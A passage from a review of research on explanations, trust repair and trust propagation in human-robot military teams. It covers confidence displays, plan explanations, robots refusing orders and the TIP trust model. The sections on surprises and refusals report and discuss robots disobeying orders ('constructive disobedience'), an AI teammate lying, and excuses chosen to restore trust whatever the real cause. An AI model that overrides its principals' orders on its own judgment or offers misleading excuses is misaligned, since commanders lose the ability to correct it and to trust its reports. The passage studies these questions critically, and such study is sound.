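The confidence figures were useful because another sensor sometimes picked up signs of danger when the camera missed gunmen, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence on only those buildings. Wang and colleagues suggest that a participant could adopt a simple rule, such as ignoring any report below 75 percent confidence. Participants who saw the sensor observations could similarly put on their gear if the camera found nobody but the microphone picked up hostile conversation. A robot with only a camera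 would have had no conflicting evidence, and its confidence might have stayed high when it was wrong. Engineers would therefore have to check that a real robot's confidence falls when it makes mistakes before expecting a similar benefit.

Wang and colleagues were also concerned that people who saw confidence figures felt they understood how the robot made decisions. A figure of 78 percent may help someone decide whether to put on protective gear, but it doesn't show how the robot reached its conclusion or that its camera needs repair.

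*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, raises a related objection to research by Wang and colleagues. It points out that their measure of trust was self-reported, so it is unclear whether people trusted the robot more because they understood it. The objection affects any claim that explanations worked by improving understanding, but not the data on people's decisions, which the software logged. The next experiment gives some reason to doubt that explanations worked that way.

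### Students at a military school

For the 2018 follow-up, *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 students aged 18 to 23 from an American military college, who took part for extra course credit. One of the researchers, Ericka Rovira, was at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point. The students had closer ties to the armed forces than the online volunteers, but few had any reconnaissance experience, and they too worked in a simulation.

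Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings and believed the robot was new each time. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. The penalty for an injury was now three minutes, and a team failed if it took more than ten minutes to enter all the buildings. Half of the robots gave a confidence figure, and the rest gave only a verdict. The researchers also varied whether the robot looked like a dog or a machine, and whether it acknowledged its errors and promised to learn from them.

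| Average result | No explanation | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Feeling of understanding it (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (0–1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Students followed the robot they distrusted nearly nine times in ten, more often than they followed the one they trusted. Wang and colleagues suggest that students relied too much on the robot that gave no explanations, made poor decisions as a result, and then gave it low ratings.

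They also take the 78.9 percent rate as evidence of good calibration, because it nearly matches the robot's 80 percent accuracy. But random refusals could produce the same match, so the share of correct decisions is better evidence. Following every report would have made 80 percent of decisions correct, and students who were shown confidence figures did better. By the same rough calculation, they followed about a third of the robot's wrong reports, compared with nearly all of them without explanations.

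After the first mission, before students could compare robots, trust averaged 5.00 with a confidence figure and 2.91 without one. It is therefore unlikely that students rated the silent robots lower only because they had also worked with robots that gave more information. The robot's appearance had a significant effect only after the first mission, when students trusted the dog-like version less (3.58 compared with 4.39). Acknowledging errors and promising to improve had no significant effect overall.

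In the test of understanding, students had to name the components that needed repair, which were the audio and video processing units. They did worse when the robot gave a confidence figure, although they felt that they understood it better. Wang and colleagues think that students with explanations may have used them to make decisions without considering where the recommendations came from. Students without explanations had to work out what was wrong from experience. A confidence figure may therefore help a corporal keep her squad out of danger but leave her less able to tell a technician what is wrong with the robot.

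### Choosing between two plans

Much military software proposes whole plans, which are less simple to accept or refuse than a scout's verdict. In IMPACT, a research project across three American armed services, an operator defended a coastal base by supervising unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that responded to suspicious activity. The operator set an objective, and a planning agent chose vehicles and routes. The operator could then adjust the plan or choose another.

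Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, who used a simplified version of this system. In each of 24 scenarios, participants saw two plans and knew which one the agent preferred. Additional alerts supported the preferred plan in five of every eight scenarios and the alternative in the other three. Each participant worked through eight scenarios with level 1 information only, eight with reasoning added, and eight with predictions and uncertainty also added.

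The agent was wrong often enough for the researchers to count both misuse (accepting its preferred plan when the other was better) and disuse (rejecting its preferred plan when it was right). Both fell when participants saw the agent's reasoning, alone or with further information, so they weren't simply becoming more or less inclined to agree with it. Participants reported more trust when they had all the information. Earlier research had found that giving operators more to read increased their workload or slowed their responses, but Mercado and colleagues found neither effect.

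In the first experiment, participants who saw predictions also saw how uncertain those predictions were. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a second experiment. They compared people who saw only plans and reasoning with people who also saw predictions and people who also saw both predictions and uncertainty. Overall, uncertainty information improved decisions. The gain was clearest when the preferred plan was wrong, with a similar trend when it was right. Trust ratings did not rise significantly.

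Barnes and colleagues do not say in their summary how many people took part in these two experiments, or whether they were soldiers, so it is hard to judge how well the results would apply to a military unit. Both experiments were also simulations in which a better plan always existed and alerts provided the evidence for it. An operator on a real base may have to choose between two poor plans without such evidence.

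IMPACT also suggests that an operator may not always need to see a machine's reasoning. In the full system, Barnes and colleagues write, the planner's processing is opaque to the operator. The operator can, however, see a graphical comparison of the plans on measures such as fuel consumption and time to reach the target. This may be enough to choose the better plan, especially if the operator has information that the planner lacks, such as that a particular boat has to return early.

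### Convoys and infantry squads

A busy operator may not have time to study a detailed comparison. RoboLeader, an Army Research Laboratory project, tested a software agent that supervised several vehicles for one person. In the convoy experiments, participants oversaw a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. When something unexpected happened, the agent suggested changing the route.

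Wright and colleagues varied how much of the agent's reasoning they displayed. Barnes and colleagues report that short text explanations reduced misuse but superfluous information made performance worse, so showing more reasoning did not always make people less complacent about the agent's suggestions. One likely cause is that reading the explanations drew participants' attention away from the threats, and someone who can't read a long explanation in time may accept the suggestion.

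Throughout the RoboLeader research, gaming experience, spatial ability and people's confidence in controlling their own attention also affected how they worked with the agent. Barnes and colleagues conclude that designers should adapt training and decision aids to individuals. Armies that issue the same equipment to thousands of people may find this difficult, but a simple start would be to let operators choose how much of the agent's reasoning they see.

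The Autonomous Squad Member project studied a small robot that moves with an infantry squad and adapts to its tactics. Soldiers keep the final say, but the robot often has to react before anyone can approve its actions. In one simulation, people reported more trust in the robot when they were shown its reasoning than when they saw only its actions and plans. Adding predictions with uncertainty did not raise trust further. In a follow-up, predictions improved both trust and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them), but uncertainty again made no difference.

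These results seem to conflict with those from IMPACT, where showing uncertainty helped. Barnes and colleagues say more research is needed on the environments and formats in which uncertainty should be shown. The results may differ because of what people could do with the information. An IMPACT operator who saw that the preferred plan was doubtful could choose the other one, and a participant in Wang's experiments could put on protective gear. Someone watching a squad robot that has already changed direction has fewer ways to act on uncertainty. The squad-robot findings also concern trust and awareness, so they don't show whether people caught more of the robot's errors.

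### Explaining agents that learn

Most of the explanations so far came from software whose parts already had meanings, such as a sensor reading or a fuel estimate. Deep reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error and stores what they learn in a neural network, where no single number corresponds to "gunmen" or "fuel". Someone has to translate the network's calculations into terms an operator knows, and the translation may be wrong.

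RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability) is an attempt to do this for the U.S. Air Force. According to Charles River Analytics' *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making*, the company received a $1.8 million contract to develop it. Its engineers are compiling a dictionary of concepts that operators understand and using a causal model to connect those concepts to the agent's internal decision-making. The interface is meant to show which features were critical to a decision and what the agent predicts will happen next, much like levels 2 and 3 of the SAT model.

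JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), a trade press article, reports that explanations gave people in a user study a more accurate idea of how an agent worked, helped them use it more effectively and increased their trust, and that all three results were statistically significant. The article credits the study to the RELAX team and is based on an interview with Jeff Druce, the project's lead scientist, on the podcast From the Crows' Nest. But Druce says in the interview that the study took place "under a former project" some years earlier and provided a springboard for RELAX, so it is not evidence about RELAX itself.

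The former project was probably CAMEL, which Druce also discusses in the interview. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it. Charles River Analytics reports that players of the strategy game StarCraft II understood an agent more accurately and scored higher when they had CAMEL's explanations. Many of these were counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed a decision. For example, a player who asked why the agent attacked might learn that it would have retreated if a particular enemy had been 50 percent healthier.

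The study Druce describes had a sensible design. His team knew in advance where the agent would do well or badly, and participants had to choose when to use it. The team also scored participants' accounts of the agent against its real reasons for acting. But neither the interview nor the article gives the number of participants or any scores, or shows whether trust rose only where the agent was good.

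Another experiment by Druce's team, reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021), shows why those details matter. The team studied an agent that played Amidar, an old video game about collecting points and avoiding enemies. The agent looked like a skilful strategist because it appeared to hide from enemies and wait for them to pass. But when the researchers removed a single enemy, the agent's average performance became significantly worse. It had been using the enemies as cues for what to do and had not learned a robust strategy.

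The explanation was designed to expose this weakness. A graph showed how inaccurate the agent's estimate of its prospects was, and how far the current position was from anything in its training. Short texts explained the graph, and coloured borders showed whether the agent would still play well after small changes to the game. Eighteen people watched the agents play, some with this interface and some without.

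The abstract reports a statistically significant increase in both trust and acceptance, but the results section supports only the increase in acceptance. Trust was 3.32 out of 5 with explanations and 2.6 without, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). Acceptance rose from 2.67 to 4.02, but its questions were mainly about whether the interface was useful and easy to use. Participants with explanations also had about 15 minutes of training, while the others had less than five. Explanations made only a slight difference when participants had to predict how the agents would perform. Druce and colleagues concede that people may not have gained a significantly better understanding of the agent. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real improvement, but it mostly found that people liked the interface.

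### What the wider research measures

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that research on explaining learning agents routinely leaves people out of its evaluations. When researchers do include people, they usually ask participants how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. These answers are opinions, so Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation.

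*CausalXRL* (2026), a paper on causal explanations of agents' behaviour, still assesses explainability and trust by how far participants agreed with statements, for example that the explanations helped them understand. It interprets the high average ratings as evidence that participants found the explanations highly effective. Students in Wang's second experiment also felt that they understood the robot better with explanations, but they did worse at naming its faulty parts.

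Reviews offer no simple rule about how much to explain. Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed methods and evaluations from 2017 to 2025 and divided explanations into those that state reasons explicitly and those that give people cues from which to infer them. They emphasise that task complexity and the format of an explanation matter too. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with non-experts in which only a combination of two kinds of explanation gave people a better understanding of an agent than no explanation did. Superfluous information did harm in the RoboLeader study, but its participants also had a convoy to protect. An explanation that helps someone study an agent at leisure may be too long for someone who is driving.

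Barnes and colleagues review mixed evidence on workload. The first IMPACT experiment found no added burden, but earlier research showed signs of one. Barnes and colleagues consider shared decision-making between people and machines very promising, but say it needs more research before armed forces make it part of large-scale operations.

Some newer experiments test what people can work out for themselves. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compare explanation methods by whether people can identify an agent's goal. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examines whether people can tell if an update has made an agent better or worse, a problem that any unit with regular software updates will face. Participants gave feedback to an agent in a simple grid world, then compared its behaviour before and after an update. They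 tended to assume that their feedback had helped. Demonstrations chosen to highlight the differences between the two versions made participants significantly better at detecting when an update had made the agent worse.

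## What happens when a machine surprises its team or declines an order?

Most of those experiments asked people to judge a machine's answers. A machine that chooses its own actions can also do something nobody expected or ordered. Suppose the corporal sends her robot up to the third floor, and it stops on the second-floor landing. Its motor may have failed. It may have detected that the next flight of stairs won't bear its weight, a problem she can't see from the street. Or its software may give too high a priority to saving the battery, so it is disregarding an order it could carry out. Her tablet shows the same motionless robot in all three cases.

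An army has to treat these cases differently. If the robot is broken, the corporal should send it to a technician. If it has found rotten stairs, she should leave it where it is. If it is disregarding orders, she should tell the captain, who may withdraw it from the company. Until somebody looks at the stairs, the robot's explanation may be her only evidence of which case she is dealing with.

Such surprises will probably become more common. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can give more autonomous robots a goal without specifying how to reach it, which can lead to unexpected behaviour. Officers who practise mission command accept a similar risk with their subordinates, but they can question a subordinate afterwards.

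The explanation's value as evidence depends on how often the robot would give it after a sound decision and how often after a fault. Suppose the corporal thinks a stop is equally likely to be either, and her tablet shows the message "stairs unsafe". If the robot gives that message in 90 percent of sound stops and 30 percent of faulty ones, the probability that this stop is sound rises from 50 to 75 percent. If it gives the message equally often in both, perhaps because its software picks whichever reason operators find most acceptable, the probability stays at 50 percent, however sensible the message sounds.

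### Reasons for a surprise

A trust violation is an event that damages trust, and trust repair is an attempt to restore it. Much of the research on repair concerns apologies, which are poorly suited to a robot that surprised people by doing the right thing. Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) therefore tested explanations in *Explanations and trust*. They showed 148 online participants videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later left it. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers compared four versions of the robot's explanation for leaving the path.

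Trust in the robot fell after it left its path, as did ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity. The declines were smallest when the robot explained its change of course by citing what it had detected in its surroundings. After the surprise, participants also held the robot more responsible and its human partner less responsible. However, they only watched and never had to decide whether to let the robot continue.

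An explanation can also lower trust. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, gave 156 participants from Prolific, an online recruitment service, scenarios in which a human or AI teammate did something questionable. Explanations raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order and lowered it in one that had lied to its human teammates. Perhaps explaining disobedience can show that the machine was serving the team, while explaining a lie confirms that it deceived people on purpose. If so, participants were responding to what the explanations said. But given this result, a company that tuned its machine to keep trust high would have reason to make it explain disobedience and keep quiet about lies.

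### An error or a choice

When a surprise does harm, the explanation determines what kind of failure people think they have seen. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, studied this for the Dutch Ministry of Defence with 44 students, mostly Dutch. Each student followed a partner who could supposedly detect explosives on two simulated reconnaissance missions. Half the students had a human soldier as their partner and half had a four-legged robot, but a researcher in the next room controlled both. The partner first steered the student safely around an explosive. After the partner's next instruction, a blast went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no damage.

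In one mission the partner then blamed an error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it said it had chosen to advise the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. Students rated the partner before the blast, after the blast, and after the explanation.

| Average rating (1–5) | Before the blast | After the blast | After the explanation |
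|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner admitted an error, all three ratings recovered significantly, and benevolence and integrity almost returned to their starting levels. After it described a choice, only ability recovered, and benevolence fell further. This difference in pattern accounted for about 17 percent of the variation left after the analysis set aside the other effects (partial eta squared = 0.173). Students also liked the partner that had made a choice much less (partial eta squared = 0.347), but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no detectable difference. Kox and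 colleagues suggest that the two may have seemed too alike, since both were characters on a screen.

The recovery in perceived ability after the error is odd, because a robot whose sensor is too weak to detect one explosive may well miss the next. An operator could tell a robot that chose speed to choose safety next time, but that wouldn't fix a weak sensor. Kox and colleagues offer two reasons for the recovery. Students may have taken the admission of fault as a sign that the partner understood what had gone wrong. Some also separated the partner from its equipment, and one wrote that the human partner had "trusted his device". That distinction makes sense for a soldier carrying a detector, but not for a robot, because a bad sensor makes the robot itself less capable.

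The lower benevolence ratings are easier to defend, because the partner had knowingly put the student at risk. A commander might still approve, because the students were ordered to search the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible, and a partner that hurried was following part of that order. The same honest explanation could therefore make the soldier behind the robot trust it less but satisfy the officer who sent them both.

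Every student received some explanation, so the experiment can't show how far the ratings would have recovered without one. It does show that words alone can change what people believe about identical events. The blast was the same in both missions, and the students couldn't tell from what they saw whether the partner had missed the explosive or knowingly taken the risk.

### How trust recovers after a refusal

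Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tracked trust during a game in which a robot teammate declined a request. The 38 participants, 14 in person and 24 online, searched a burning building and needed the robot's help with some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else evacuate. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and gave the others the reason.

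| Average trust during the game (1–10) | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to limit the initial loss of trust, but by the end trust had almost fully recovered among players who received it. The difference between the groups at that point was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal at first and weigh the reason for it later. A squad might therefore give an officer a very different opinion of its robot a minute after a refusal than half an hour later.

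A longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives weaker support. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the reason and 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues treat only the first drop as significant, but the two are nearly the same size. Their statistical test also ignored that each pair of scores came from the same person, which can hide a consistent fall. The messages also differed in tone. "I'm busy" is curt, so some of the benefit may have come from politeness.

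Trust is harder to restore after repeated failures. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, promise or explanation brought trust back to its original level after several violations. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90 percent of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63 percent after two. The robot's apology made them feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. In *Robot Broken Promise* (2023), a robot that made a promise and then broke it lost more trust than one that had offered a general apology.

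### The case for constructive disobedience

Webb's robot was right to refuse, since a person's life mattered more than a fire that could wait 30 seconds. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory use the term constructive disobedience for cases in which a machine declines an instruction in order to follow a higher rule or serve the instruction's purpose. Their main argument concerns epistemic misalignment, their term for when the machine and the person hold different beliefs about the situation. A captain gives an order based on what he knows. If a robot on the spot detects something he doesn't know that would have changed his mind, it can serve his intent only by declining the order.

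It is hard for the robot to estimate what would have changed the captain's mind. The captain may already suspect that the stairs are rotten, and may want a view from the third floor badly enough to lose a robot for it. To decline rightly, the robot needs to assess accurately both the condition of the stairs and how much the captain would risk.

Briggs and Wasylyshyn tested whether people trust a machine that refuses for a good reason. Their 55 participants, volunteers from two U.S. Navy warfare centres with an average age of about 42, read a story about two warehouse robots. Both robots received an order to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One obeyed, and the other refused and cited the safety rule.

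Participants trusted the refusing robot more on every scale. Their intention to rely on it was 4.38 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.86 for the obedient robot, a large effect (0.98 standard deviations). On a single question about trustworthiness, scored from 0 to 5, the refusing robot received 3.75 and the obedient robot 2.84. But participants rated the refusing robot slightly less predictable, and they wanted a way to monitor its decisions just as much as they did for the obedient robot. That seems sensible, because a robot that refuses a dangerous order may also refuse a safe one.

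Participants learned from the story that the pallet would block the exit, so they knew the refusal was right, whereas the corporal on the street would not have known. Briggs and Wasylyshyn did not test robots that refuse without good cause or overlook real hazards, and they warn that such mistakes could reduce trust in a machine more than simple obedience would. They also cite work by Malle and Phillips in which people's trust depended on whether the robot's decision matched their own moral view. People may trust refusals they agree with, which would do little to help an officer who needs to be told he is wrong.

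### Who answers for a refusal

A military critic can accept all of this and still object to giving machines the same freedom, because a machine, as Kox and colleagues put it, has nothing to lose and nothing to gain. A corporal who declines an order has to answer for it, and she knows when she refuses that she may lose her rank or face a court martial.

Few corporals would refuse an order on a whim when refusing could end their careers, so the captain also has some reason to think she has seen something serious. A robot risks nothing by refusing, so he can't draw the same conclusion from its refusal.

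Testing can help a commander judge whether to trust a robot's refusal. Engineers can put a robot through thousands of staged orders and count how often it refuses wrongly, which nobody can do with a human soldier. If a robot has refused wrongly only once in a thousand trials, its refusal is strong evidence against the order, provided that conditions in the field resemble the trials. But testing doesn't settle who is responsible when a refusal gets someone killed. An army would have to decide in advance which of the robot's programmers, or which officer who approved the rules for refusing, will answer for the death.

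Lyons and colleagues observed that participants shifted responsibility to the robot after a surprise. This is worrying for military teams, because soldiers who did the same might stop looking for the person responsible. It is unknown whether soldiers would react this way, since the participants were online volunteers watching videos.

An army could reduce the problem by having the robot pause and ask. The corporal would see "stairs unsafe, confirm order" and either confirm it or call it off, so a person would make the decision. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* similarly recommends that a robot request human confirmation or switch to a safer fallback after repeated errors. But asking takes time, and it fails when the enemy is jamming the radio. A commander would still have to set a default for those moments, and a robot set to always obey will sometimes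 carry out a disastrous order.

### Telling an honest reason from a good excuse

Most of these experiments measured whether trust recovered, but few could show whether the recovery was justified. In Webb's game, the robot was helping someone evacuate, but the players couldn't see it, and for all they knew it was stuck in a doorway. The same message from a stuck robot would presumably have restored their trust just as well.

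Excuses may restore trust better than honest reasons. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. Designers who judge explanations by how much trust they restore will therefore tend to choose ones that blame outside circumstances, whatever the actual cause.

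Ratings are also a poor guide to what people do in danger. *The Development of Overtrust* describes an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided people to an exit, either correctly or not. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the building with smoke. People followed the robot even after they had seen it fail or when they noticed that it was going the wrong way. In the team's earlier virtual simulations, people had not followed a faulty robot. The main experiments on surprises and refusals described here all used games, videos or written scenarios, so soldiers under fire might rely on a robot far more than those results suggest.

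A better study would vary the cause of the robot's behavior separately from the explanation. Sometimes the robot would stop because the stairs were unsafe, sometimes because of a fault, and sometimes because its software had disregarded the order. Each kind of stop would come with a true reason, a false but plausible one, or none. Participants would need some way to check the cause, such as a second camera or the robot's log, and checking should take time, as it would on the street. They would then have to accept the refusal, repeat the order or withdraw the robot.

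Researchers could then compare how often people accept sound and unsound refusals, and calculate d-prime from the two rates as for any other machine output. If a false reason makes people accept unsound refusals as readily as a true reason makes them accept sound ones, the explanations are only reassuring them. Each participant would have to face many refusals, because a single one, as in Webb's game, can't show whether that person can tell good refusals from bad. The researchers should also reveal the cause of the refusal afterwards and run another mission. Trust should then rise if the refusal proved sound, and stay low after a fault until someone has repaired the machine.

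Soldiers with their real commander would be the best participants, because rank affects who dares to overrule whom. The study would have to take place on a training range, where engineers can plant a known fault, because after a real battle the company will usually have moved on before anyone can test the stairs.

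## How does trust in a machine spread between teammates?

When the robot stops on the landing, the corporal can read its message and send someone to look at the stairs. The squad leader across the street only hears her account over the radio. Most research on trust in machines pairs one person with one machine, so it can't show how someone like the squad leader comes to trust a robot he has never used. In *TIP*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) model how trust grows from both direct experience, like the corporal's, and indirect experience, like the squad leader's.

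### How a person updates their trust

TIP stands for trust inference and propagation. The model expresses a person's trust in a robot as a number from 0 (no trust at all) to 1 (complete trust). Behind this number are two running totals, α for the person's positive experiences of the robot and β for the negative ones. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each rating between 0 and 1 is. Its average is the expected trust:

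expected trust = α / (α + β)

Someone with totals of 2 and 2 has an expected trust of 0.5, and so does someone with totals of 20 and 20. But the second person has a longer history with the robot, so one more success or failure will change their trust much less.

After using the robot, the person adds to both totals:

αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + s · pₖ

βₖ = βₖ₋₁ + f · p̄ₖ

Here k is the round of work, pₖ measures the robot's success in that round and p̄ₖ its failure. The constants s and f measure how strongly this person reacts to success and failure. If a robot is right 60 percent of the time, the trust of someone who weighs successes and failures equally will eventually settle near 0.6. If they weigh successes twice as heavily as failures, it will settle near 0.75, so even long direct experience doesn't guarantee calibrated trust.

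The second rule covers hearsay. Suppose person x hears how much a teammate, y, trusts robot A:

αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + ŝ · t(x,y) · [t(y,A) − t(x,A)]⁺

βₖ = βₖ₋₁ + f̂ · t(x,y) · [t(x,A) − t(y,A)]⁺

In these formulas, t(x,y) is x's trust in teammate y, t(y,A) is the trust in robot A that y just reported, and t(x,A) is x's own trust in the robot from the previous round. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. A report higher than x's own trust therefore adds only to the positive total, and a lower one adds only to the negative total. The constants ŝ and f̂ set how strongly x reacts to good and bad reports, respectively.

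Guo and colleagues assume that people communicate their trust as a single number and report it truthfully, though a sergeant might question both assumptions.

### Fifteen pairs and two drones

To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 30 people (average age 25) work in pairs on a simulated search for threats. They report no military background for them. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one of two drones, assigned at random, and checked ten locations. They had three seconds per location to look at four camera views and press "Danger" or "Clear", while the drone highlighted any view in which it detected a threat. One drone was 90 percent accurate and the other 60 percent.

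A screen then showed how many right choices the participant and the drone had made. Participants rated their trust in the drone they had just used and sent the rating to their partner. After seeing their partner's rating, they rated the other drone and the partner.

TIP's typical error in reproducing these ratings was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, on the scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only direct experience had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

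The comparison favoured TIP, though. The direct-only version is the same model with ŝ and f̂ set to zero, so TIP had two more constants to fit for each person and drone, and the researchers measured the errors on the same ratings they had used to fit the constants. The direct-only version also can't predict any change in a drone's rating during a session in which the participant used the other drone. The result is good evidence that people's trust changes when all they have is a teammate's rating, but weaker evidence that it changes in the way the formula describes. Predicting later sessions from earlier ones would have been a harder test. For some participants, whose trust went up and down from session to session, TIP could follow only the general trend.

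The partners' ratings were also unusually well informed, because everyone saw the drone's score before rating it. Soldiers in the field rarely learn how many of their robot's reports were right.

### An overconfident corporal

An invented case shows what can happen under the hearsay rule when a teammate's opinion is wrong. The robot is right about 60 percent of buildings like this one, but the corporal has had a lucky month with it and rates her trust in it at 0.95. The squad leader has never used the robot and starts with totals of 2 and 2. He trusts the corporal at 0.9, and his ŝ is 4. Her first report adds 4 × 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.50) = 1.62 to his positive total. The table also covers two more reports, then a day on which he checks ten buildings with the robot himself (with s and f both 1).

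| Invented example | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he hears anything | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| After the corporal's first report | 3.62 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| After her second | 4.72 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| After her third | 5.61 | 2.00 | 0.74 |
| After ten buildings of his own, six reports right | 6.21 | 2.40 | 0.72 |

A single report raises his trust in the robot above its real accuracy. If he had trusted the corporal at only 0.3, the same report would have raised his trust in the robot to 0.56. A mistaken report about the robot can therefore do the most damage when it comes from the person with the best reputation in the company.

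His own experience then corrects his trust very slowly. Without the corporal's reports, his trust after the same ten buildings would have been 0.52. The model adds hearsay to the same totals as experience, and once added it carries the same weight, so successes he never saw still count when he encounters the robot's first mistakes.

In the model, repetition also counts as new evidence. A soldier's trust rises each time the corporal repeats her opinion, even if she formed it only once. Real people may notice the repetition, and the size of these effects depends on an invented value of ŝ. Still, a soldier who hears the same opinion from three friends may well treat it as three separate opinions, even if all three friends got it from the corporal.

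TIP takes the squad leader's trust in the corporal as given and has no rule for updating it once he finds out that the robot is worse than she claimed.

### Trust as a property of the team

Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2021) proposed the term "distributed dynamic team trust" for trust that is spread across a team of humans and machines and changes as they work. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) quotes their definition, which includes "both interpersonal factors and technical factors" over time. Research on single pairs usually leaves these out. Huang and colleagues suggested modelling this trust through networks of who interacts with whom, and acknowledged that the approach still needed experimental data.

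Webb and Hunt expect each teammate to estimate the others' capability, predictability and integrity, partly from what they observe and partly from what others tell them. Teams that form in an emergency have no time for this, so they have to rely on what researchers call swift trust, which draws on information from elsewhere, such as a certificate or past dealings with the service that supplied the robot. Webb and Hunt also argue that the trust a team needs varies with its task. A squad may trust its robot enough to let it search a building, but not enough to let it choose between watching a target and helping a civilian leave. They propose that the machine hand such choices to a person, and they include the command hierarchy among those whose trust matters. Only some parts of this framework have been tested so far.

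A simpler way to describe a team's trust is to average it. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* to decide which robot should get which task. In their simulations, models that included trust generally allocated tasks better in teams of ten people and ten robots than in small teams, but the people were simulated too. Averaging also hides where trust comes from. If the corporal rates her robot at 0.3 and three friends who have only heard about it rate it at 0.9, the average is 0.75, although the only person who has used the robot distrusts it.

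### Soldiers with armed robotic vehicles

The closest thing to a field test with soldiers was the Army's Soldier Operational Experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how 12 soldiers trained and fired live ammunition with armed robotic vehicles, which they controlled from inside modified armoured vehicles. Four soldiers operated the armoured vehicles, and eight served as operators or gunners for the robotic ones.

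The soldiers had little trust in the robotic vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.43 for autonomous capability, while gunners rated them 3.50 and 2.00. The soldiers did many tasks by hand, and in discussions afterwards they said they worried about safety and reliability. The vehicles were at an early stage of development and had technical faults.

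The gunners rated the autonomy low even though they had never used it to drive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. The ratings fit that idea, since a gunner who gave some weight to an operator's complaints would distrust the autonomy, but less than the operator did. A gunner could also have noticed how slowly the vehicle moved in autonomous mode, or that the operator kept taking over. With eight people and no record of who told whom what, the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

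Soldiers who worked less directly with the robots did not trust them more. The crews of the armoured vehicles had little to do with the robots' driving or weapons during the gunnery. On a 13-question survey about the gunnery, they gave average ratings of 2.15 and 2.66 out of 5, while those who ran the robots gave 2.97 and 3.34.

Brewer and colleagues also analysed what crews said during four gunnery runs. They report in their abstract that better crews communicated more formally and used more words of perception, such as "look" and "saw". They give figures only for the perception words, which made up about 6 to 8 percent of the talk in a typical run and about 4 percent in the run with the lowest score, compared with 2.7 percent in ordinary language. They think such words might indicate how well a crew is working, and perhaps its trust. But a crew that finds its targets has more to say about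 what it sees, so the talk may simply reflect good shooting.

The earlier Wingman simulation with West Point cadets offers little evidence on how trust spreads, because the commander did most of the talking. Crowell and colleagues studied soldiers in a combat-vehicle simulator and found that trust in human teammates was related to how much soldiers said, their emotional tone and how closely their styles of speech matched, while trust in the autonomy was related to how descriptive their language was. However, the researchers examined about 300 variables, and about 15 would appear significant by chance alone at the usual 5 percent threshold.

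### When the machine fails, do people trust each other less?

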